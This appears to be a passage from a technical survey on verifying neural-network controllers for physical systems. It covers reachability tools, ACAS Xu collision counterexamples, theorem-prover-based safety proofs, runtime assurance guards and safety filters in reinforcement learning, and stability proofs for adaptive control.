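The docking spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations look stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear form of the speed limit. The benchmark also leaves almost no margin, because at the corner of the starting set nearest the target, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach could prove the property once the range of starting speeds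 was halved. A neural certificate, like the one Mandal and colleagues used for docking, avoids enclosing the motion step by step.

CORA could not determine whether the double pendulum was safe with the "less robust" network, but two other tools proved that it was. CROWN-Reach, an extension of the verifier α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach split it into 72. The "more robust" network violates its own, tighter requirement. CORA verified the quadrotor, but JuliaReach could do so only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. It therefore makes sense to try another tool or a finer split before blaming the controller for an "unknown" result.

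The training method affects how hard the computation is as much as the tool does. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The standard network was trained on individual states, and the robust network on whole sets of inputs. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one.

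Some results depend on how the control loop is modeled. immrax models the network as adjusting its output continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each output until the next decision. With continuous updates, a single-pendulum controller fails, although the other three tools proved it correct. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, CORA proved one encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot picks the worst one.

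The tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances as in 2025, but some ran faster. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### The ACAS Xu networks in flight

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. The networks compress an early prototype's large table of advice by a factor of a thousand. Every second, the system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

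Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They count it as a collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and the program checks for this once a second. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

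They first added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision. With rounded inputs, a network amounts to a finite table, and a program can run it on every relevant entry, whatever its size or structure. The search then works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them, counting the possible previous advisories and whether the aircraft are closing vertically.
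2. For each cell, compute exactly which states lead there in one second under the given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat with the states that are left. If none are left, the collision cannot happen. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet away (10 nautical miles), beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete run from a permitted start to a collision.

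When the search finds such a run, the program replays it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe.

It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case a slow aircraft, flying at 140 feet per second, starts turning once a much faster intruder comes into range. The turn is too late, and the two pass 309 feet apart. A larger range might prevent this.

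In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the slow aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then issues more than 50 right-turn advisories in a row, which bring the aircraft back into that path and within 254 feet of the intruder. Without the system there would have been no collision. In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input causes the collision.

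Earlier proofs about the individual networks did not rule out any of this, because each proof covers only a single piece of advice. A network that always advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching may still advise it too late, or give bad advice a second later.

Random simulation finds some of these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch. Across 150 million simulations of this kind, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Simulations are also usually used to compare the number of collisions with and without the system, and a system can reduce that number while causing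 new collisions.

For aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result covers few unmanned aircraft. It also applies only to a system that includes the rounding step. Bak and Tran suggest that designers could build that step in, since it usually reduces performance only slightly and makes this kind of proof possible.

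### Five seconds and all time

Each proof in the competition covers only a limited period. The proof for the cruise control benchmark covers five seconds, and the car in front is still travelling at about 23 m/s at the end of that period. A longer horizon takes more computation and gives the errors more time to grow, and a cruise controller would still have to be safe on trips that last longer than the horizon.

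A finite computation can sometimes cover all time. After ten cycles, every car in the braking example has stopped within 20 m of the obstacle. Within that distance, s is at most 5, so the network never commands a positive acceleration and the cars stay stopped. In general, it is enough to show that a later enclosure lies inside an earlier one, because the same argument then repeats forever. Inflated enclosures make this hard to show.

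*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a control rule already proved safe for all time in differential dynamic logic. VerSAILLE turns this rule into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. If the network meets the condition, the proof also applies to the closed loop, so there is no need to enclose the system's motion.

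Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a toy car whose controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep the position p positive. The controller decides at least every T seconds. Choosing only velocities with p + Tv > 0 is safe forever, by induction with the invariant p > 0. A network N that picks the velocity therefore has to satisfy

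**p > 0 → p + T·N(p) > 0.**

This condition concerns a single output, so a network verifier can check it. If it holds, the system stays safe over time, because the induction proof already covers the system's motion.

The same method works for the braking network. The induction proof showed that a cycle at acceleration a reduces the margin d − v²/(2B) by (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + Tv), where the stopping time replaces T if the car stops during the cycle. The network is safe if the margin is at least as large as this loss in every state with v² ≤ 2Bd. It meets this condition at speeds up to 20 m/s, although it failed the stricter test in the previous section, which required full braking whenever full acceleration would be unsafe. Whenever it brakes at less than full force, at least 9.6 m of margin is left after the cycle. A car with a speed limiter set to 20 m/s will therefore never hit the obstacle.

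Without the limiter the test fails, and this time the car really can crash. At a speed of 30 m/s and a distance of 90 m, it has exactly enough room to stop. But s is 10 there, so the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s², which makes a collision unavoidable.

### Checking the condition, and what it revealed

The condition for the car contains v², but the usual network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and passes the simplified problems to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples it returns are false alarms caused by the approximation. Near each counterexample, a ReLU network equals a single linear function, so an exact solver can check the original constraint there without analyzing the whole network.

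They first tried the method on a car that follows another, with the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd, where d and v are now relative to the car in front. A network with four layers of 64 neurons chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting many training runs in the unsafe regions the program had identified. The program then proved the network safe for trips of any length, except for a tiny region in which the cars are less than 8 cm apart. The proof took 124 seconds. Of four reachability tools from the 2022 competition, only one could prove anything about this task. It took 711 seconds to prove that the car stays safe for a tenth of a second when it starts from one of 0.009% of the states.

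The main test was vertical collision avoidance, where networks with 270 ReLU neurons tell a pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either. The rule came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. Each of the eight networks checked applies after a different previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
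| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

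In one unsafe case, the system's advice is to climb at at least 1,500 feet per minute. The network then changes the advice to a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide, although better advice would have kept them apart.

The two positive results cover only intruders in level flight and leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is now a shortage of networks that are safe for all time.

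Prebet and colleagues later applied VerSAILLE to single-lane highway driving, where the other car can also change its speed. They found unsafe behaviour in both networks they examined. This was partly because the simulator used for training did not match the written specification of how the cars behave. A network can learn to drive well in such a simulator and still break a rule proved from the specification.

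### Letting a theorem prover check the sets

Like network verifiers, reachability tools may contain mistakes and rounding errors, and researchers have formally verified only parts of the zonotope methods. Proving a whole tool correct would be prohibitively expensive, so Hellwig and colleagues check its results instead. They let an unverified tool compute a set S of states and, for each state in S, the inputs that a controller may choose. KeYmaera X then has to confirm that

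- after one control period, the system is back in S;
- during the period, it stays within the safe states;
- the actuators can deliver every permitted input.

The system may leave S between two decisions as long as it remains safe. Hellwig and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X's logic that these conditions imply safety for all time. The guarantee covers any controller, trained or not, that chooses only permitted inputs.

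A Taylor model bounds the motion during one period, and the proof shows that the model's error interval always widens faster than the true error can grow. The remaining step is to show that one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general procedure for arithmetic is too slow for this, since the zonotopes usually have ten to twenty vectors each. But the containment has a short witness, which expresses the inner zonotope in terms of the outer one.

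In one dimension, let λ and μ range from −1 to 1, so that 1 + 2λ covers the interval from −1 to 3 and 4μ covers the interval from −4 to 4. Setting μ = 0.25 + 0.5λ makes the two expressions equal. Since 0.25 + 0.5 is at most 1, μ stays between −1 and 1, so the first interval lies inside the second. For larger zonotopes, a fast numerical program finds the coefficients, and KeYmaera X only has to multiply and compare. The coefficients contain small rounding errors, so Hellwig and colleagues proved a version of the rule that remains valid despite these errors if the inner zonotope fits with a small margin.

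They tried the method on two small systems, the jet engine and a point mass with disturbances, each with two state variables and a control period of 0.1. For the point mass, they confirmed the final containment by looking at a plot, though their rule would let them prove it in KeYmaera X.

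## Verified guards around an unverified controller

Runtime assurance may make it safe to use a controller that nobody can verify, by checking each of the controller's actions before the plant receives it. The unverified controller proposes an action, a verified monitor tests it in the current state, and a verified backup takes over if the action fails the test. According to Clark and colleagues, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the original concept for advanced flight controllers, and it was prominent by 2002.

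The monitor checks much less than a network verifier such as VerSAILLE, which has to prove that the network's action is acceptable in every state. The monitor evaluates a similar condition for one state and one action at a time.

### Why no proposal can cause a violation

Let us say that a state is safe for the backup if the backup could take over there and keep the system out of the unsafe set forever. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the states that are safe for it are those with room to stop, v² ≤ 2Bd. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an algorithm whose guarantee amounts to this theorem:

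**Suppose the system starts in a state that is safe for the backup. Suppose also that the monitor accepts an action only if every state it can lead to before the next decision is safe for the backup, and that the backup acts whenever the monitor rejects an action. Then the system never enters the unsafe set, whatever the unverified controller proposes.**

The proof is an induction over control cycles. By assumption, the first cycle begins in a state that is safe for the backup. Now suppose any cycle begins in such a state. If the monitor accepts the proposal, the states that follow are safe for the backup because the monitor has checked them. If it rejects the proposal, the backup acts, and the states that follow are safe for the backup because each lies on a recovery that never reaches the unsafe set. Either way, the next cycle begins in a state that is safe for the backup, and the system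 reaches no unsafe state before then.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, and the controller proposes full acceleration. Half a second later, the car would be 49.75 m away and moving at 21 m/s. It would need 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor accepts the proposal. Checking the end of the cycle is enough because the margin only shrinks during the cycle. If the car were instead 50 m away at the same initial speed, accelerating would leave it only 39.75 m in which to stop, so the monitor would reject the proposal and the car would brake fully. After half a second of braking, it would be 40.6 m away at 17.5 m/s and could stop with 10 m to spare. The threshold for accepting full acceleration at 20 m/s is 54.35 m, as calculated in the induction proof.

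The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses the acceleration it proposes. The controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, and a manufacturer can retrain a network without repeating the proof. The proof also holds if the controller adjusts its parameters θ while driving, because the guard's test depends only on d, v and the proposed acceleration. When the car is 90 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s, the braking network of the previous sections accelerates and causes a crash. With the guard, the car brakes instead and stops exactly at the obstacle.

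The proof relies on the monitor, the backup, the model of the plant and the measurements, and the monitor must finish its test before the action takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Switches, shields, filters and generated monitors

The car's guard is an example of the Simplex architecture, which came from Carnegie Mellon University. It is a plain switch that passes on either the proposal or the backup's action. The monitor must recognise states that are safe for the backup. If a formula such as v² ≤ 2Bd describes those states, the monitor predicts one state and checks whether it satisfies the formula. Such formulas are hard to find for complicated systems, and the available methods often give a region much smaller than the true safe region.

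The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state. For the proposal at 60 m, it would simulate full braking from 49.75 m and 21 m/s. The simulated car stops after 4.2 seconds, 5.65 m before the obstacle, so the monitor would accept the proposal. The simulation only has to end in a region already known to be safe, such as standing still short of the obstacle. An aeroplane's recovery can end in circling, since it cannot stop in the air, and a spacecraft's can end in a safe orbit.

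If the monitor tests each recovery plan by simulation, even the backup can be unverified. The monitor stores the most recent plan that passed, and if the search for a new one fails, the system follows the stored plan to the end. A neural network can therefore suggest the recovery plans. Hobbs and colleagues explain two drawbacks of this approach. Errors in the model matter more as the simulation gets longer, and a simulation that checks only sample instants may miss a violation between them.

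A guard can also have several backups. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Huang and Zhu compute, for each of several controllers, a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. A learned program chooses among the controllers to save energy, and the guard rejects a choice if the current state lies outside that controller's set. These sets are hard to compute. For one network that controls an oscillator with two state variables, a single polynomial approximated the network so loosely that the computed set was empty. Dividing the state space into parts and using a separate polynomial in each cut the error bound from 0.27 to 0.10.

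Shields work on a finite model of the plant. A program marks the unsafe states, then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. For each remaining state, it lists the actions that lead only to unmarked states. During operation, the shield looks up the list for the current state. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A shield can remove the unsafe options before the learner chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterward. For a car or a drone, the designer first has to divide the continuous states into finitely many cells, so shields scale as poorly as the grids of Hamilton–Jacobi analysis.

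A filter based on a control barrier function solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the input closest to the proposal that satisfies h' ≥ −α(h). For the car, with α(h) = κh, it limits the acceleration to at most B(κm/v − 1), where m is the margin. At 50 m and 20 m/s, m is 10 m. With κ = 2 per second the limit is 0, so the filter holds the speed when the controller proposes to accelerate, whereas the Simplex switch would brake at 5 m/s². With κ = 0.5 the filter brakes at 3.75 m/s². At 60 m and the same speed, it brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the switch still allows full acceleration. A small κ therefore gives gentler interventions that begin earlier.

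The ModelPlex method derives monitors from a model already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. For the car, it produces a test that accepts a proposed acceleration only if one of the three choices in the car's program allows it.

Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the derivation moves the difficult reasoning offline, so the monitor only does arithmetic on measurements. A proof connects the monitor's test to the safety theorem, so nobody has to translate the theorem into code by hand. ModelPlex can also generate tests of the motion itself, like the one that detected the wet road. If such a test fails, the system switches to a fallback, which is certain to work only if the real motion stays within a known distance of the model.

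*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presented justified speculative control, an early system that combined learning with such monitors. While observations fit the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof permits, and Fulton and Platzer proved that the safety result carries over to the learning system. When an observation contradicts the model, the learner stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. This response is sensible, but the original proof no longer covers it. They tested the system on a simple model of cruise control.

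| Form | What the designer must supply | Computation at each decision | Response to a bad proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a formula | a backup, and a region it never leaves | one predicted state and a formula | the backup acts |
| Simplex with simulation | a way to propose recoveries, and a small safe region where they end | a simulated recovery | the backup acts |
| Shield | a finite model of the plant | a table lookup | a listed action replaces it |
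| Barrier-function filter | a valid control barrier function and the equations of motion | a small optimisation problem | the nearest permitted input |
| ModelPlex monitor | a model with a safety proof | arithmetic on measurements | a fallback from the proved model |

### Needless and repeated intervention

Suppose a car starts 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and its controller always proposes full acceleration. The Simplex switch brakes for three cycles, allows one cycle of acceleration, and then brakes for six more until the car stands 0.9 m from the obstacle. The car lurches forward twice more before it stops for good, 20 cm away. This rapid switching, called chattering, is safe here but would be unpleasant for passengers and bad for the brakes.

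One remedy is to latch the backup, which means leaving it in control until a release condition holds, for example until a person has looked at the problem. Latching reduces the switching but interrupts the task for longer. A barrier-function filter avoids abrupt switches but requires more computation. A learning controller's reward can include a penalty for each correction. Mitsch suggests also including the monitor's margin in the reward, so that the learner gets a warning before it does anything unsafe.

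A guard may also intervene when there is no danger. If the designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the guard must be designed for 4, which raises the threshold for full acceleration at 20 m/s from 54.35 m to 65.4 m. On a dry road, every rejection between those two distances is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold would make the guard miss real dangers on a wet road. A guard that estimated the road's grip could remove most of the extra 11 m, but the proof would then have to cover those estimates as well.

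The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does little harm, with Auto GCAS, a system that steers fighter jets away from the ground. Pilots might switch it off after a single false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often a guard acts, how much it changes the input, and how close the system is to the boundary when it acts. Because a guard that never lets the car move also satisfies the theorem, these figures are worth reporting alongside any safety proof.

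### What a guard costs in performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal guard does not worsen a learner's performance in the long run, even though, as Mitsch points out, shielding limits the learner to options that engineers have already verified. The ideal guard changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained forever.

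The core of the proof treats any controller and the guard together as a single safe controller, which earns the same reward in the real world as the original controller does in the guarded one. The guard also never alters the actions of a controller that is already safe. The best reward in the guarded world therefore equals the best reward that any safe controller can earn. If a learning algorithm would converge to the best controller without a guard, it also does so with one, although the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

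The experiments used a simulated car on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside walls. Both guards used the same learned fallback. One guard simulated the fallback until the car stopped, and allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unguarded methods did. With either guard, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unguarded methods.

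The theorem compares the guarded learner with the best safe controller, and an unsafe controller may still collect more reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) shows the difference in an experiment with a simulated drone. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight that went slightly outside its permitted area, so tracking it perfectly would have violated the safety limits. The guard was a predictive filter, which plans the next 20 steps at each decision and, among the inputs that allow a safe plan, picks the one closest to the learner's proposal. The return is the total reward, at most 250. Each row gives the average over five training runs, and the penalty weight sets how heavily each correction by the filter counted against the learner.

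| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violations penalised | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
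| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

Adding the filter to a controller that had trained without it cut the return by 10%, from 222.1 to 200.2. Training with the filter recovered most of that loss, but so did training without it and penalising violations. The two methods' returns, 210.3 and 214.1, differ by little compared with the spread of about 14 in each figure. The filter mainly improved safety during training, where violations fell from at least 67% of steps to about 0.2%. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so that it always had a solution. No violations occurred in the final tests with the filter.

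Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. The filter is therefore more worthwhile on real hardware, where each step is slow anyway, than in a fast simulator. Results were similar on a real drone, which made five flights with each controller. The return was 264 out of 375 for training without a filter or penalty, 312 with only a penalty, and 316 with the filter.

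*FAITH* (2026), which describes a method for learning both the filter and the controller, reports a similar effect. When the controller trained without the filter, its return dropped because it had not adapted to the filter, and safety also fell slightly. A new controller trained with the finished filter did about as well as the original. Designers can therefore reuse a filter for new controllers, as Oh and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

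### When the guard comes off

Two rows of the drone table show a return of over 210 with the filter and less than 35 without it. These controllers had come to depend on the filter. The car example shows how this can happen. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the Simplex switch replaces proposals of 1 m/s² and 2 m/s² with full braking. Both proposals lead to the same good outcome, so training gives the learner no incentive to brake. Researchers call this action aliasing.

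In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to find out how often a controller comes to depend on its guard. They used four types of guard, two learning algorithms and ten random seeds, and the tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. On the pendulum, controllers trained with a guard did equally well without it. In two-dimensional docking, one set-up succeeded in 92% of attempts with the guard and 34% without. Penalising the controller when the guard intervened narrowed the gap, to 73% with the guard and 46% without. Whether a particular controller became dependent varied with the random seed, so a developer has to test each one.

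The controllers in this study that were most reliable without a guard had also trained without one and received a penalty for violations. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a guard and penalising the controller for each intervention. The Simplex switch with a formula was the best guard for learning, which they attribute to its intervening only at the last moment and so giving the learner more varied experience. They also tried to reproduce earlier comparisons that favoured safe learning methods, and found that most of the claimed advantages disappeared once the methods being compared started from the same conditions and were tuned equally carefully.

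In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulate three robots crossing an arena with four obstacles. They trained one standard learning algorithm with a barrier-function filter, and its robots collided in 98.3% of episodes when the filter was removed. They wanted to do without the filter because it has to process every pair of robots, so its computing time grows from 0.3 ms for three robots to 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the control period.

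Training only on the actions that the robots actually executed reduced collisions to 8%. The program also generates situations just before a collision, which the filter would normally prevent, and trains the controller to imitate the filter's response. With both changes, there were no collisions in this task.

A controller that imitates the filter imperfectly can still be safe if there is a buffer around each obstacle. Suppose the controller violates the barrier condition by at most ν, so that h' ≥ −αh − ν for a fixed α > 0. If h fell to −ν/α, the right-hand side would be zero, so h could fall no further. A buffer wider than ν/α therefore prevents collisions forever. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a version of this for robots that set their velocity directly. They measured safety by experiment for robots that control their acceleration, because the error from discrete time steps can take up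 most of the buffer in that case.

Without the filter, robots that saw only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. By the 3/n rule, this supports a collision rate below about one in 600 episodes, which is far weaker than a proof. The same approach had collisions in 7% of episodes when sixteen robots crossed the arena, a case outside its training conditions. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

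A controller's dependence on the guard does not weaken the safety theorem as long as the guard stays on, because the theorem holds for any controller. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter on, since all their controllers violated the limits without it, including those whose return was unaffected. Dependence does matter if the guard can fail or switch itself off, because a controller that has learned to rely on the guard cannot serve as a second defence.

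### Late signals, wrong measurements and missing backups

The monitor tests the measured state, which may differ from the real one. If the measurement error has a known limit, the designer can add that limit to the margin. For example, if the distance reading can be up to 2 m too high, the threshold for accelerating rises by 2 m. Delays also raise the threshold. If a command takes 0.1 s to reach the brakes, the car may accelerate for 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s before it starts to slow down, which raises the threshold at 20 m/s from 54.35 m to 57.3 m. Clark and colleagues point out that the monitor itself adds to the delay, so the analysis must include its worst-case running time.

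No margin covers a sensor that has frozen or failed completely, so designers also check that signals keep arriving and have plausible values. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that stops the guard from acting on bad data. Stopping the guard is reasonable if the main controller is an alert pilot, but it would leave a learned controller running without a guard, probably with the same faulty sensor. A system with a learned controller therefore needs a fallback that works without that sensor.

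The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a state that is safe for the backup. A guard switched on when the car is 34.75 m from the obstacle at 21 m/s can only reduce the speed of the crash. If the system starts in a safe state, a Simplex guard always has the backup as a safe action, but a barrier-function filter may have no safe action, as the earlier wet-road example showed. Gadipudi and colleagues face this problem with robots that control their acceleration, which can coast towards an obstacle in a state where no available acceleration meets the constraint. Their filter then allows the robot to violate the constraint at a penalty. The robots had no collisions in training, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will avoid collisions in those states.

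A backup can also protect against one danger while creating another. A robot that is physically attached to another may damage it with a sudden evasive movement, even if the movement avoids every obstacle in the model. An aircraft may have separate guards against hitting the ground, hitting other aircraft and entering forbidden airspace, each with its own recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This design is easy to extend, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. The alternative, a single manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers, takes much more time and money to develop.

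## Proofs for controllers that change in operation

A guard keeps an adaptive controller safe by overriding it. A proof can also cover the adaptation itself, but this requires an invariant that includes both the plant's state and the adjusted parameters θ. Control engineers have known how to find such invariants for simple plants since the 1960s.

### One function for the tracking error and the estimate

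Suppose a plant obeys dx/dt = ax + u, where u is the control input and a is a constant that the designer doesn't know. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer describes the desired behaviour by a reference model, here dxₘ/dt = −xₘ + r, where r is the command. If a were known, the input u = −ax − x + r would make the plant behave exactly like the model. The controller has to use an estimate â instead:

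u = −âx − x + r.

Let e = x − xₘ be the tracking error and k = a − â the error in the adapted gain. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

de/dt = −e + kx.

The term −e shrinks the error, but kx may push it either way. The classical argument therefore combines both errors in one function,

V = e²/2 + k²/(2γ),

where γ is a positive number, the adaptation rate. By the chain rule,

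dV/dt = −e² + k(ex + (1/γ) dk/dt).

The bracket vanishes if dk/dt = −γex. Since a is constant, the controller can achieve this by changing its estimate at the rate

**dâ/dt = γex,**

which contains only quantities it can measure. Then dV/dt = −e², so V never rises.

Suppose e(0) = 0, |k(0)| ≤ 2 and γ = 100. V starts at no more than 4/200 = 0.02, and e²/2 never exceeds V, so |e| ≤ 0.2 for all time and for any command. The function φ = V − 0.02 is a barrier certificate for the closed loop with state (x, xₘ, â), and it is valid for every value the estimate â takes.

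The proof holds even if the estimate â never becomes accurate. For example, if the command and the state are both zero, the tracking error ex is also zero, so â does not change, even if it is wrong.

Prasanth, Chen and colleagues, in *Approximate Verification of a Class of Adaptive Control Systems*, use a similar adaptation law for plants with several state variables, where a becomes an unknown matrix. They point out that designers usually prove only that the error eventually goes to zero. Designers then tune the controller in simulation to keep the error within limits before that, but simulation can't guarantee that it stays there. Their method finds a region that contains every state the adaptive loop can reach, including under disturbances. It searches for a polynomial v that never rises faster than the squared size of the external inputs. If that squared size adds up to at most 1 over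 the whole run, v can rise by at most 1 from its starting value, which limits the states the system can reach. They use a theorem about polynomials on bounded regions to turn the search into a linear program.

### Small lags that the model leaves out

V is certain to fall only if the plant obeys dx/dt = ax + u. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated a case where it does not. Their controller was designed for a plant with one state variable and a response time of one second, but the simulated plant also had two lags about fifteen times faster, which hardly affect its response to slow commands.

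A plant with one state variable tolerates any amount of stabilising feedback, so the stability proof sets no upper limit on the adapted gain. With the two extra lags, the loop becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17. Rohrs and colleagues could drive the gain past that limit with a command containing a fast oscillation, or with a steady command and a small oscillating disturbance. With the disturbance, the controller could perform well for a long time before it failed.

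The plant from the derivation above shows how a gain can drift like this. Let a, r and â all start at zero, and let the sensor reading y oscillate around x with an amplitude of 0.1, too fast for the plant to follow. The reference state is zero, so the measured error is y and the adaptation law becomes dâ/dt = γy², which means the estimate can only rise. The average of y² is 0.005, so with γ = 100 the estimate rises by about 0.5 per second. If the actuator responds through two lags of 0.05 s each, the loop becomes unstable when the gain â + 1 exceeds 40, which happens after about 80 seconds.

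Fast adaptation makes this worse. In theory, the tracking error is at most |k(0)|/√γ, so raising γ from 100 to 10,000 lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.02. But the drift also becomes 100 times faster, and when x is near 1, e and k oscillate at about √γ, or 100 radians per second instead of 10. Lags that the designer could neglect at 10 radians per second may well matter at 100.

Engineers responded by changing the adaptation law in several ways. The controller can stop adapting while the error is smaller than the noise, let the estimate leak slowly back to a nominal value, or confine it to a known range. The proof still holds when the estimate is confined. If the designer knows that |a| ≤ 2, the controller holds â at 2 whenever the law would push it higher. Because a is at most 2, holding â there only stops k from growing, and V still never rises. The gain then stays at or below 3. A full proof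 for the plant with lags would still need a model that includes them.

### A neural network that compensates for damage

Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* analyses the kind of design that NASA flew on a modified F-15. The state contains the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates. A reference model converts the pilot's command into desired rates, and an ordinary feedback controller corrects deviations from them. Damage adds an unknown term f to the aircraft's equations of motion. A neural network is meant to cancel f with a weighted sum Lᵀβ, where β is a list of fixed functions and the weights L change in flight.

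For each axis, let e be the desired rate minus the actual rate, i the integral of e over time, and δ = Lᵀβ − f the amount by which the network misses the damage. Then

de/dt = −Kₚe − Kᵢi + δ, di/dt = e.

Tiwari fixed the form V = e² + bi² and let QEPCAD, a program for solving formulas about real numbers, find b and the bounds. If b equals Kᵢ, the terms containing i cancel, leaving dV/dt = −2Kₚe² + 2eδ. V therefore falls whenever |e| is larger than |δ|/Kₚ. From this he obtained two properties, which hold for any damage, any initial weights and any functions β:

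- If δ² never exceeds 1, e² always returns to 1 or less.
- With no assumption about δ, e² always returns, at least in the limit, to 0.05δ² or less.

Both are liveness properties, because they require the error to return but don't limit how large it gets in between. They also don't depend on the learning rule, so both would still be true if the network's weights changed at random.

QEPCAD returned b = 10 and a bound that fits Kₚ = 5, so the calculation seems to have used Kₚ = 5 and Kᵢ = 10, but the gains listed in the paper give Kᵢ = 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. The argument also works for those gains, but each axis needs its own b, and the factor 0.05 becomes 0.125 for yaw.

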